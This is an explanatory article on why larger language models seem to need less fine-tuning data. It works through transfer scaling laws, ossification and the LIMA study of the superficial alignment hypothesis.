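# Larger models need less fine-tuning data: transfer scaling and the superficial alignment hypothesis

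## Pretraining, fine-tuning and what it means to need less data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build these models in two steps. In pretraining, they train the model on trillions of tokens of general text. In post-training, they use far less material, specially prepared, to adapt the model to answer questions, solve problems or follow a company's rules. Much of this second step is commonly called fine-tuning.

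Larger models often seem to need fewer fine-tuning examples to learn a new task, and a small set of good examples can do much to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Both may happen because the model has already learned most of what the examples are supposed to teach. Researchers still disagree about whether this explanation is right and which tasks it applies to.

### From raw text to assistant

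The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models make a good worked example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data and the amounts used at every stage of training. Most developers keep these details private.

In the first stage, pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable as an assistant. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both follow questions in web documents.

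Pretraining and fine-tuning are less distinct than their names suggest. After the main pretraining run, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called "midtraining". Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in that data to prepare the model for post-training, so the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on instructions before post-training began. Judging whether fine-tuning taught a model something therefore requires knowing what its base model was trained on.

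Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Each example pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate, and the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step was trained on about 2.25 million of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but counts only the tokens of the response, with the prompt serving as context. The mechanics of SFT therefore can't settle whether it teaches a model new things or only selects from what the model already knows, because training on this objective gave the model all of its knowledge and could presumably add more.

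In preference training, the model sees a better and a worse response to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 used 200,000 such pairs and a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The better response in each pair came from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family, and no person judged the pairs. Other developers pay people to choose between responses. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists selecting preferences among its crowd workers' jobs.

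Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model prompts without responses to imitate. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. For mathematics, the scorer can be a program that compares the answer with a reference, and for code it can be a set of tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. For open conversation, Olmo 3 used another language model as the scorer. Its RL stage used roughly 105,000 prompts.

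The order of training stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models from stage to stage. One of them, Apertus 1.5, goes through RL before preference training and ends with a separate alignment stage. Another, a variant of Olmo 3, goes straight from the base model to RL.

The original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, of which about 47 were spent on pretraining and its extensions. (Parameters are a model's adjustable weights, and a model's size is the number of them.) On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after preference training and 72.5% after RL. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 85.3%, 85.2% and 85.4% after the same stages. Preference training and RL seem to have improved problem-solving and left knowledge almost unchanged. But there is no score from before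 SFT, which used 2.25 million examples, so we can't tell from these results what SFT itself contributed.

### Loss, accuracy and power laws

Researchers mainly measure progress by benchmark accuracy and loss. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right, and it is usually what people care about. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A token's loss is 0.69 nats (the unit of loss) if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if the probability was one in a hundred.

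Loss is less meaningful to a user than accuracy, but it changes much more smoothly. If a model raises the probability of a right answer from 5% to 30%, its loss drops, but its accuracy may not change, because a wrong answer can still be more probable. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) chose loss in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* partly because it is easier to find simple equations for loss than for accuracy on a task.

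Lower loss doesn't always mean better work on the task. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama, on four datasets from real customers, and compared their loss with scores from graders built for each task. Lower loss went with better scores when the model, dataset and fine-tuning method were held fixed, but not across families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but did those tasks worse. Loss and scores also diverged when the models went through the same 5,000 examples more than about twice, with loss getting worse while scores held steady or improved. A finding that larger models need less data to reach a given loss therefore doesn't, on its own, show how well they do the task.

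The simple equations are mostly power laws. For fine-tuning data a common form, which *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses, is

$$L(D) = E + A \, D^{-\beta}$$

where *D* is the amount of data, *E* is a floor that no amount of data can get below, and *A* sets the scale. The exponent β carries most of the interest. Suppose it is 0.1. Then ten times the data does this to the part of the loss above the floor:

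$$10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$$

If loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.1, then ten times the data reduces the loss by about a fifth. Halving the loss takes about a thousand times the data, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. With an exponent of 0.2, it takes thirty-two times the data. A power law can also include model size, with a separate exponent. Papers differ in which Greek letter they use for each exponent, so "data exponent" and "size exponent" are safer names.

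Power laws are useful in practice because they extrapolate. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a developer can fit one to many small training runs and forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it. In the best-known pretraining laws, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Kaplan and colleagues also found that a larger model reaches a given loss in pretraining after fewer tokens than a smaller one. Applying this finding to fine-tuning takes some care, because "needs less data" is ambiguous.

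### Three meanings of needing less data

The *data to target* is the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs to reach a given score, such as 60% on a test. The *return per example* is the improvement from multiplying the data by a given factor, which matters to someone who already has a dataset and is considering one ten times as large. The *saturation point* is the amount of data beyond which performance no longer improves.

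These can come apart completely. Here are invented accuracies for a small model and two large ones, after fine-tuning on different amounts of data:

| Fine-tuning examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 40% | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| Large model A | 62% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| Large model B | 62% | 65% | 66% | 66% |

The small model needs 10,000 examples to reach 60%. Both large models are past that mark with 100, so they need at least a hundred times less data to reach the target. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the small model gains 10 points, model A gains 11 and model B gains 1. Model A therefore needs far less data than the small model to reach the target and also gains slightly more from each new batch. It is still improving at 100,000 examples, when the small model has nearly stopped. Many people picture model B when they hear that large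 models need little data. It learns what it can from a few examples and then levels off.

A team that tried only 100 examples could not tell A from B, even though it should keep buying data for A and stop for B.

Whether larger models gain less from more fine-tuning data can depend on how the gain is measured. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000 and then 15,000 examples, using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the network. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on one dataset and about 8% on another, and the percentages were nearly the same at all three sizes. (If the loss floor were zero, those would be data exponents of roughly 0.2 and 0.08.) The larger models started from a lower loss, so they needed less data to reach any given level. This also made their gain slightly smaller in nats, since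 the same percentage of a lower loss is a smaller amount. Accuracy is harder to interpret because it stops at 100%, so a model close to that limit has little accuracy left to gain, however much it might still learn.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained with RL on mathematical reasoning. It finds that larger models reach a lower test loss with the same data, though the advantage grows much more slowly beyond 32 billion. This is good evidence that larger models need less data to reach a given loss, but it doesn't show that they run out of things to learn sooner.

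Saturation is the hardest of the three to define, because a curve that follows a power law never quite stops falling, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Hernandez and colleagues set it at the amount of data that gives 99% of the performance that unlimited data would give. Saturation also depends heavily on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on 30 specialised tasks, with between 50 and 5,000 examples each. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it barely changed until well into the series and then rose sharply. Most of the curves had levelled off by somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Je and Raffel summarise each curve by the area under it, after rescaling it to run from the untuned model's score to the best attainable one. This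 is a sensible way to compare tasks, but it combines a quick start and an early plateau in one number, and the study can't show the effect of model size because it tested only one model.

Even a real plateau may be specific to the training method. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on a stronger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, which looks like saturation. But Olmo 3 improved again when they used preference training on pairs of responses, one from the same stronger model and one much worse.

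Some evidence suggests that smaller models saturate first. O'Neill and colleagues saw a 1.7-billion-parameter model overfit sooner than 8-billion-parameter ones on the same 5,000 examples. This evidence is weak because they were repeating old examples at that point rather than adding new ones.

### Three views, and who should care

In the transfer view, which comes from Hernandez and colleagues, pretraining has the same effect as adding a certain amount of fine-tuning data, and this amount grows with model size. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use. The opposing view is that post-training can teach skills and facts that the base model lacked.

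Each view suggests different learning curves. Under the transfer view, a larger model starts further along, as though it had already seen some of the examples, but the view doesn't specify what happens later. The superficial alignment hypothesis most naturally predicts model B, since the model has only a limited amount of format to learn. If post-training teaches new abilities, curves like model A's should be common, at least on hard tasks. None of these predictions is strict. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a review by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), finds published results on both sides of the argument over whether SFT gives a model new abilities.

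Whether fine-tuning teaches format or skills affects how much data is worth paying for. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting more than ten million instruction-response pairs for a small bilingual model and keeping fewer than 100,000 for supervised fine-tuning. The discarded pairs probably had little value if fine-tuning teaches format, but some may have been worth keeping if it teaches skills. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a cheap test before paying for more data, which is to fine-tune on 1% and 10% of the existing data and see how performance changes with the amount used.

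Forecasters need to know when a model's abilities are settled. If post-training is mostly elicitation, meaning it gets a model to use abilities it already has, then those abilities are in place when pretraining ends, and a test of a badly elicited model will understate them. If post-training teaches new abilities, a model can keep gaining them for as long as it is trained. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers ran the RL stage of the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days, starting from the same base model. Its score rose from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025. The two sides disagree about whether such gains come from new abilities or from better elicitation of existing ones.

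The answer also matters for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Opus 5 aims to make its behaviour fit the values in a written constitution. If such training selects among behaviours the model learned from pretraining text, a modest amount of data could be enough. But the result would then depend heavily on what that text contained, and a modest amount of different data might select something worse. If values have to be taught like a skill, developers must supply enough examples to cover the situations that matter, and using a larger base model may not greatly reduce the number needed.

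## The transfer view: pretraining multiplies fine-tuning data

The transfer view began with an experiment at OpenAI on how much English helps a model learn Python. Hernandez and colleagues used transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They trained some models only on Python, starting from random weights. They pretrained others on 24 billion characters of English from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and the rest on half English and half code in other programming languages, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. They then fine-tuned both pretrained groups on Python.

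The Python dataset contained 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, of which 3% served as the test set. Model size and the amount of Python each varied by a factor of about ten thousand, and every model trained until its loss on unseen Python stopped falling. Each result is therefore roughly the best loss a model of that size could get from that much Python.

The fine-tuning continued next-token prediction on a different kind of text, with no prompts, model answers or human judgements. This is closer to what developers now call midtraining than to SFT.

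With a small, fixed amount of Python, the models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew. The pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly than when they had plenty of Python. Pretraining on English was making up for some of the missing Python, and the aim of the experiment was to measure how much.

### Reading transferred data off a loss curve

For a model with 40 million parameters, plotting loss on Python against the amount of Python it trained on gives two curves, a higher one for the model trained from scratch and a lower one for the model pretrained on English. A horizontal line from a point on the lower curve, say at 300,000 characters, meets the higher curve at the amount of Python the from-scratch model needs to reach the same loss.

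Hernandez and colleagues call this amount the total effective data. Subtracting the 300,000 characters the pretrained model was fine-tuned on leaves the *effective data transferred*, D_T, which is the extra Python that a same-sized model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. In this example, they give D_T as about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, or roughly 300 million characters.

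A loss gap of half a nat means little to most people, but 300 million characters of code is an amount one could try to collect. Researchers still convert loss gaps into amounts of data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits a power law to the losses of one reference training method, then calculates how much data that method would need to match another. It reports only the ratio between two methods, so that the result depends less on the choice of reference.

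D_T is measured relative to a from-scratch model of the same size, so it can go up either because the pretrained model improved or because the from-scratch model uses its data poorly. A poorly tuned from-scratch model would make pretraining look more valuable than it is.

English web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent transfer might come from Python the model had already read. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added 0.3% of Python to the pretraining text. If the original text had already contained that much Python, and this explained the whole effect, the addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead increased by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the transfer came from English.

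The check is good but not conclusive. If effective data grows in proportion to the Python in the text, a stray 0.09% of Python would also produce a 4.5-fold rise. But each stray character would then have been worth more than three characters of from-scratch training, so the English would still have contributed something.

### The law and a worked example

When fine-tuning data is scarce, a simple formula describes the results:

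$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\,0.18} \, N^{0.38}$$

Here *D_F* is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and positions into numbers). For models pretrained on English, *k* is 1.9 × 10⁴, the data exponent is 0.18 and the size exponent is 0.38. For models pretrained on the mixture of English and code, *k* rises to 2.1 × 10⁵ and the data exponent drops to 0.096, while the size exponent stays the same.

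Hernandez and colleagues found this form by trial. Their plots of effective data against model size were promising but noisy. They then plotted the share of effective data that came from pretraining, on an axis that stretches values near 0% and 100%, and got straight lines with about the same slope for every amount of Python. That slope is the 0.38 in the formula. With only three fitted numbers, the formula fits well across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data.

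For the model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4 \times (3\times10^5)^{0.18} \times (4\times10^7)^{0.38}$$

$$\approx 1.9\times10^4 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4\times10^8$$

So pretraining on English is worth about 140 million characters of Python to this model. Dividing by the 300,000 characters it was fine-tuned on gives a multiplier of about 470, roughly half the 1,000 or so that Hernandez and colleagues read off the curves. A factor of two is small on a plot that covers many powers of ten, but it would matter to someone deciding how much data to collect.

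Now make the model a hundred times larger. Since 100 to the power 0.38 is about 5.8, D_T rises to about 820 million characters and the multiplier to about 2,700. Here are the formula's values for three model sizes and three amounts of Python, with the multiplier in brackets:

| Parameters | 300,000 characters | 3 million characters | 30 million characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 million | 140 million (470) | 220 million (72) | 330 million (11) |
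| 400 million | 340 million (1,100) | 520 million (170) | 780 million (26) |
| 4 billion | 820 million (2,700) | 1.2 billion (410) | 1.9 billion (63) |

(The bottom row is a mild extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiment were around a hundredth of the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.)

The multiplier changes a lot along each row. Ten times more Python raises D_T by only 1.5 times, so the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6. Hernandez and colleagues' phrase "pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data" is helpful for any single dataset, but under their formula, pretraining acts more like a large stock of extra Python that grows slowly as you add real Python. The exponent of 0.18 is much closer to 0, which would make the stock fixed, than to 1, which would make pretraining a true multiplier.

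The stock of transferred data grows even after pretraining has ended, presumably because a little Python helps the model identify which parts of what it learned from English apply to code. Comments and function names, for instance, are mostly English words.

### What ten times the parameters are worth

The best-known result of the experiment is an exchange rate: making the model ten times larger is worth about as much as having a hundred times more fine-tuning data. It follows from the two exponents. Ten times the parameters multiply D_T by

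$$10^{0.38} \approx 2.4$$

To get the same increase from data alone, you need a factor *c* for which

$$c^{0.18} = 10^{0.38}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 10^{0.38/0.18} \approx 130$$

Hernandez and colleagues round the ratio of the exponents to two, which changes the factor from 130 to 100. In the table, a model with 400 million parameters and 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data has a D_T of 340 million. A model one-tenth the size, with 40 million parameters, needs 100 times as much fine-tuning data, or 30 million characters, to reach a D_T of 330 million.

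The exchange rate partly reflects the power of large models, but ten times the parameters multiplies D_T by only 2.4. Much of the hundredfold figure comes from the data exponent, because extra fine-tuning data raises D_T so little. If that exponent had also been 0.38, ten times the parameters would have been worth just ten times the data.

The mixed pretraining makes this plainer. Its size exponent is the same, so a larger model gains exactly the same factor of 2.4. But ten times more Python now raises D_T by only 1.25 times, and the exchange rate becomes

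$$10^{0.38/0.096} \approx 9{,}000$$

After pretraining on code, D_T depends less on the fine-tuning data because the model already knows a good deal about programming. This does not mean that model size matters ninety times more.

Including code in the pretraining mix helps. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T is about 550 million characters, nearly four times the figure for English alone. The advantage is about elevenfold with almost no Python and shrinks as the amount of Python grows. Hernandez and colleagues thought even the larger figure was modest. They took it as a sign that training on Python is much better than training on other programming languages, and that people should therefore train on their real target where they can.

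They also interpret the data exponent as a measure of how far the pretraining text is from the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. This distance can depend on direction, so English to Python needn't be the same as Python to English. The size exponent didn't change when they added code to the pretraining mix, so they hypothesise that it depends only on the architecture and the target. This is a broad claim to base on two pretraining mixes and one target, and later studies have tested the size exponent on other tasks.

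### From transferred data to loss

D_T alone isn't enough to tell whether a larger model or more data would give the lower loss. Each model's D_T is relative to a from-scratch model of the same size, so two models of different sizes can have the same D_T and different losses.

How much this matters depends on how scarce the data is. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a formula for the loss of a model trained from scratch on *D* tokens of English web text:

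$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_C}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The exponents are 0.076 for α_N and 0.103 for α_D, and the constants N_C and D_C set the scale. The first term inside the brackets is the penalty for having a small model, and the second is the penalty for having little data. With a billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 3.08 nats for a model of 40 million parameters and 2.84 for one of 400 million, so the larger model has a lower loss on the same amount of data. With 50 million tokens, the two losses are 3.77 and 3.74. The larger model has almost no advantage here because the data penalty is much larger than the size penalty.

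So the hundredfold exchange rate is nearly right for loss when data is very scarce. When data is less scarce, the rate probably understates the benefit of a larger model, because holding D_T fixed leaves out part of that benefit.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest how to get the loss of a fine-tuned model directly. They take the formula above and put D_T in place of *D*:

$$L \approx \left[\left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_C}{k \, D_F^{\,0.18} \, N^{0.38}}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

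Model size now appears twice. A larger model has a smaller size penalty, and it also gets more out of its pretraining.

The formula implies that where the data penalty dominates, loss falls with fine-tuning data as a power law with exponent 0.18 × α_D. If we borrow the English value of α_D, the exponent is about 0.019, so ten times more fine-tuning data would lower the loss by about 4%. The same increase would lower the loss of a model trained from scratch by about 21%. On this account, a larger pretrained model needs far less fine-tuning data to reach a given loss, but the same proportional increase in data lowers the loss by the same small percentage in large and small pretrained models.

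These numbers are only illustrations, because the formula is a guess. Hernandez and colleagues tried to fit the original version to their own from-scratch Python runs and got a poor fit. They blame a lack of tuning, and they may be right, but the poor fit left them without a reliable equation to plug D_T into. They therefore reported effective data, because they could measure how far pretraining moved a model along the from-scratch curve without an equation for that curve.

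### Where the law holds

The formula for D_T applies only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, which ends at a tenth of the saturation point for a given model size. They estimated the saturation point from where their loss curves met. Because these estimates were noisy, they used a 99% threshold for from-scratch models and a 95% threshold for fine-tuned ones, which they describe as a judgement call.

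Above a tenth of the saturation point, the fit gets worse, especially for the models pretrained on code. This is partly because when there is plenty of Python, the loss curves for different amounts of it nearly overlap, so a tiny change in loss greatly changes the estimate of effective data. Hyperparameter tuning probably matters more there too, but the experiments included little of it and mostly used settings from earlier work on training English models from scratch. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had completed its initial rise.

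The experiment also had a single target, Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried five others: recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the company Enron, an invented encyclopedia and the genome of a house cat. Barnett used one model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned it from 15 different points in its pretraining, and fitted the loss with

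$$L = \left(A \, p^{-a} + G\right) f^{-b} + E$$

where *p* is the number of pretraining steps and *f* the amount of fine-tuning data. *G* is the "transfer gap", the part of the loss that even unlimited pretraining leaves for fine-tuning to remove. It came out at 0.17 for the mathematics papers and 2.57 for the invented encyclopedia, which seems sensible. A model can learn a lot about mathematical writing from the internet, and nothing about the biographies of people who don't exist. (The cat genome had a small gap of 0.55, which is less sensible. Barnett puts this down to the genome having little structure for any model to learn.)

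The data exponent *b* ranged from 0.06 to 0.23 across these targets. It is an exponent for loss rather than D_T, so one can't compare it directly with the 0.18, but it gives no reason to expect the Python numbers to apply elsewhere.

Barnett's formula also disagrees with the earlier one about what pretraining does. With no pretraining, the loss above the floor is (*A* + *G*) *f*⁻ᵇ. Pretraining shrinks the factor in front and leaves the power of *f* alone. Solving for the amount of data that a from-scratch model would need gives

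$$f_{\text{scratch}} = f \times \left(\frac{A + G}{A \, p^{-a} + G}\right)^{1/b}$$

The multiplier in this formula doesn't depend on *f*, so pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by the same factor however much there is. Under the formula for Python, the factor falls by a factor of 6.6 with every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data, so the two formulas can't both be right over the same range.

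I wouldn't be confident in either without more data, is the natural reaction, and the evidence supports it.

Barnett compared several other formulas and found none that did much better. But the fine-tuning sets were tiny, and the formula uses the same data exponent with and without pretraining by assumption, which is the point in dispute. The Python experiment did compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch across a wide range of dataset sizes, so its falling multiplier is better supported, at least for Python.

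The results so far concern only loss, but *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) also tracks translation quality as models get more pretraining before fine-tuning. When the pretraining text suited the task poorly and fine-tuning data was limited, translation scores sometimes rose and fell erratically while the loss kept improving along a power law. In those cases, a large D_T would not have guaranteed better translations.

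### Extrapolating to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues also used their formula to ask why GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. The formula gives zero when there is no fine-tuning data, so they put in a single character instead. By this estimate, before it sees any examples, a model of GPT-3's size pretrained on English should predict Python as well as a same-sized model trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python.

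Increasing the fine-tuning data from one character to 300, about the length of a few short examples, multiplies the effective data by 2.8. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" therefore calls it unsurprising that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when its prompt included examples. If the pretraining data includes code, the effective data at one character is 4.1 billion characters, and 300 characters of examples multiply it by only 1.7.

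If these figures are even roughly right, 300 characters had the same effect as more than 600 million. They can't have contained that much information about Python. More likely, they helped the model use what it had already learned, which is essentially elicitation.

The calculation is very speculative, as Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge. It extrapolates to models two orders of magnitude larger than their largest and datasets five orders of magnitude smaller than their smallest. It also treats examples in a prompt, which leave the weights unchanged, as equivalent to fine-tuning examples, and SuperGLUE doesn't test Python.

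### Ossification

Pretraining could hurt performance when Python data was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than after pretraining. The pretrained models still fell short with 10 or even 100 times the amount of data at which a model of their size should have stopped improving.

Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*. They suggest that pretraining sets the weights in a shape that suits English, which a small model then has trouble leaving. D_T is negative in such a case, because a model trained from scratch matches the pretrained one with less Python data. They didn't investigate whether better settings would have fixed the problem, and they thought large models might behave differently.

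Later work suggests that the settings do matter. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual learned new tasks better in fine-tuning. This held for models of up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks from mathematics to reading comprehension. One model with 1 billion parameters and a long pretraining run had its lowest pretraining loss at the usual value of 0.1, but did best after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained with 0.3. A developer who picks the base model with the lowest loss could therefore end up with one that adapts less well. The study shows that developers can partly control how well a model learns new tasks, but it doesn't show that weight decay removes ossification, because it didn't compare these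 models with ones trained from scratch.

The pretraining data also matters. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that models that had seen part of their pretraining text many times did worse after fine-tuning than models trained from scratch. Models pretrained on the same kind of text without repetition did better than those pretrained with it, so the repetition caused the worse performance.

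Too much pretraining can also hurt in what looks like the opposite way to ossification. The model seems to become too fragile to change without losing old material, rather than too rigid to take in new material. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion-token version before instruction tuning, but about 2% worse afterwards on several standard tests. In smaller models that they trained themselves, the same amount of change to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had gone on. They saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

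A developer with a large model needs to know how much target data it takes before pretraining on something else stops helping. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured this for human languages by training 2-billion-parameter models on a single language, either from scratch or starting from a model already trained on many languages. The pretrained models were ahead at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, which is far more than anyone uses for fine-tuning.

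The compute needed to reach the crossover grew as model size to the power 1.65. Since compute is proportional to model size times tokens, the number of tokens grew as size to the power 0.65, so a model ten times larger would stay ahead of one trained from scratch for about 4.5 times as many tokens. This agrees with the Python experiment, where pretraining hurt only the small models. Longpre and colleagues caution that the crossover depends on which languages the starting model was trained on and for how long, and they don't explain why the models trained from scratch eventually do better.

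## The superficial alignment view: fine-tuning selects a format

The transfer view quantifies what pretraining contributes to a fine-tuned model, but not what the model learns from fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model little beyond a way of answering. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

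Alignment here means the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant. A base model can continue a question in any of the styles found in its training data, and in this view, alignment narrows its output to text in which a helpful person answers.

The hypothesis contains one claim about where abilities come from and another about what alignment teaches, and either could be wrong while the other is right. Post-training might add a few skills even if it mostly changes format. It might also add no skills but still teach more than format, such as which requests to refuse.

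Zhou and colleagues also draw the corollary that if alignment is mostly about style, developers can tune a base model sufficiently "with a rather small set of examples". This corollary is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test, so much of the early evidence is about it. But a small set could also be enough if large models learn new skills very quickly, so confirming the corollary doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues also set no standard for "sufficiently" and don't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by restating the hypothesis in terms of program length.

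### A thousand examples

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the other 200.

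They wanted varied prompts with answers in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange they took only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and they dropped any that used the first person or referred to other answers. In wikiHow articles they replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". In many of their own examples they acknowledged the question before answering it. Much of this work went into the form of the answers, and if the hypothesis is right, form is all the model needs to learn from the examples.

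They trained for 15 passes through the data and picked the best version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. Loss was not a useful guide, because as training went on, the model's loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose while its own answers improved. O'Neill and colleagues later found much the same when they repeated a small dataset.

Zhou and colleagues then gave 300 test prompts to the resulting model, which they named LIMA, and to five others as they stood in April 2023. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and could choose neither if they saw no significant difference:

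| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer better | No significant difference | Other answer better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Alpaca 65B is the most informative comparison because it starts from the same LLaMA model as LIMA. It was fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples, 52 times as many as LIMA. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scorer is trained to predict people's preferences. Bard, Claude and GPT-4 were chatbots from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These four models all had different base models from LIMA's, so a loss to GPT-4, for example, could be due to pretraining, post-training or both.

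The Alpaca result shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 worse ones. It doesn't show that 52,000 good examples would be no better than 1,000. Zhou and colleagues looked into this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and asked ChatGPT to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. When they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples by up to 16 times, the score stayed flat. Quality did matter: 2,000 filtered examples gave a score half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones. Variety seemed to matter as well, since 2,000 Stack Exchange examples beat 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. (The two sites differ in other ways, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.)

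We would expect this flat curve if the model had only a format to learn. But the curve comes from one small model and one source of examples, and a single grade for helpfulness could easily miss an improvement in correctness.

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had only one question and one answer, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within the first three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so LLaMA had probably learned how during pretraining, and the examples elicited that ability.

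By a similar argument, most of the knowledge in LIMA's answers must have come from pretraining. The team graded 50 answers and rated half of them excellent and 6 as failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, from stand-up comedy to ordering a pizza, 45% of answers were excellent and 20% failed. The 750,000 tokens of fine-tuning data can hardly contain the facts needed for so many unrelated requests. These results give little evidence about whether more post-training could have added knowledge or skills that LIMA lacked.

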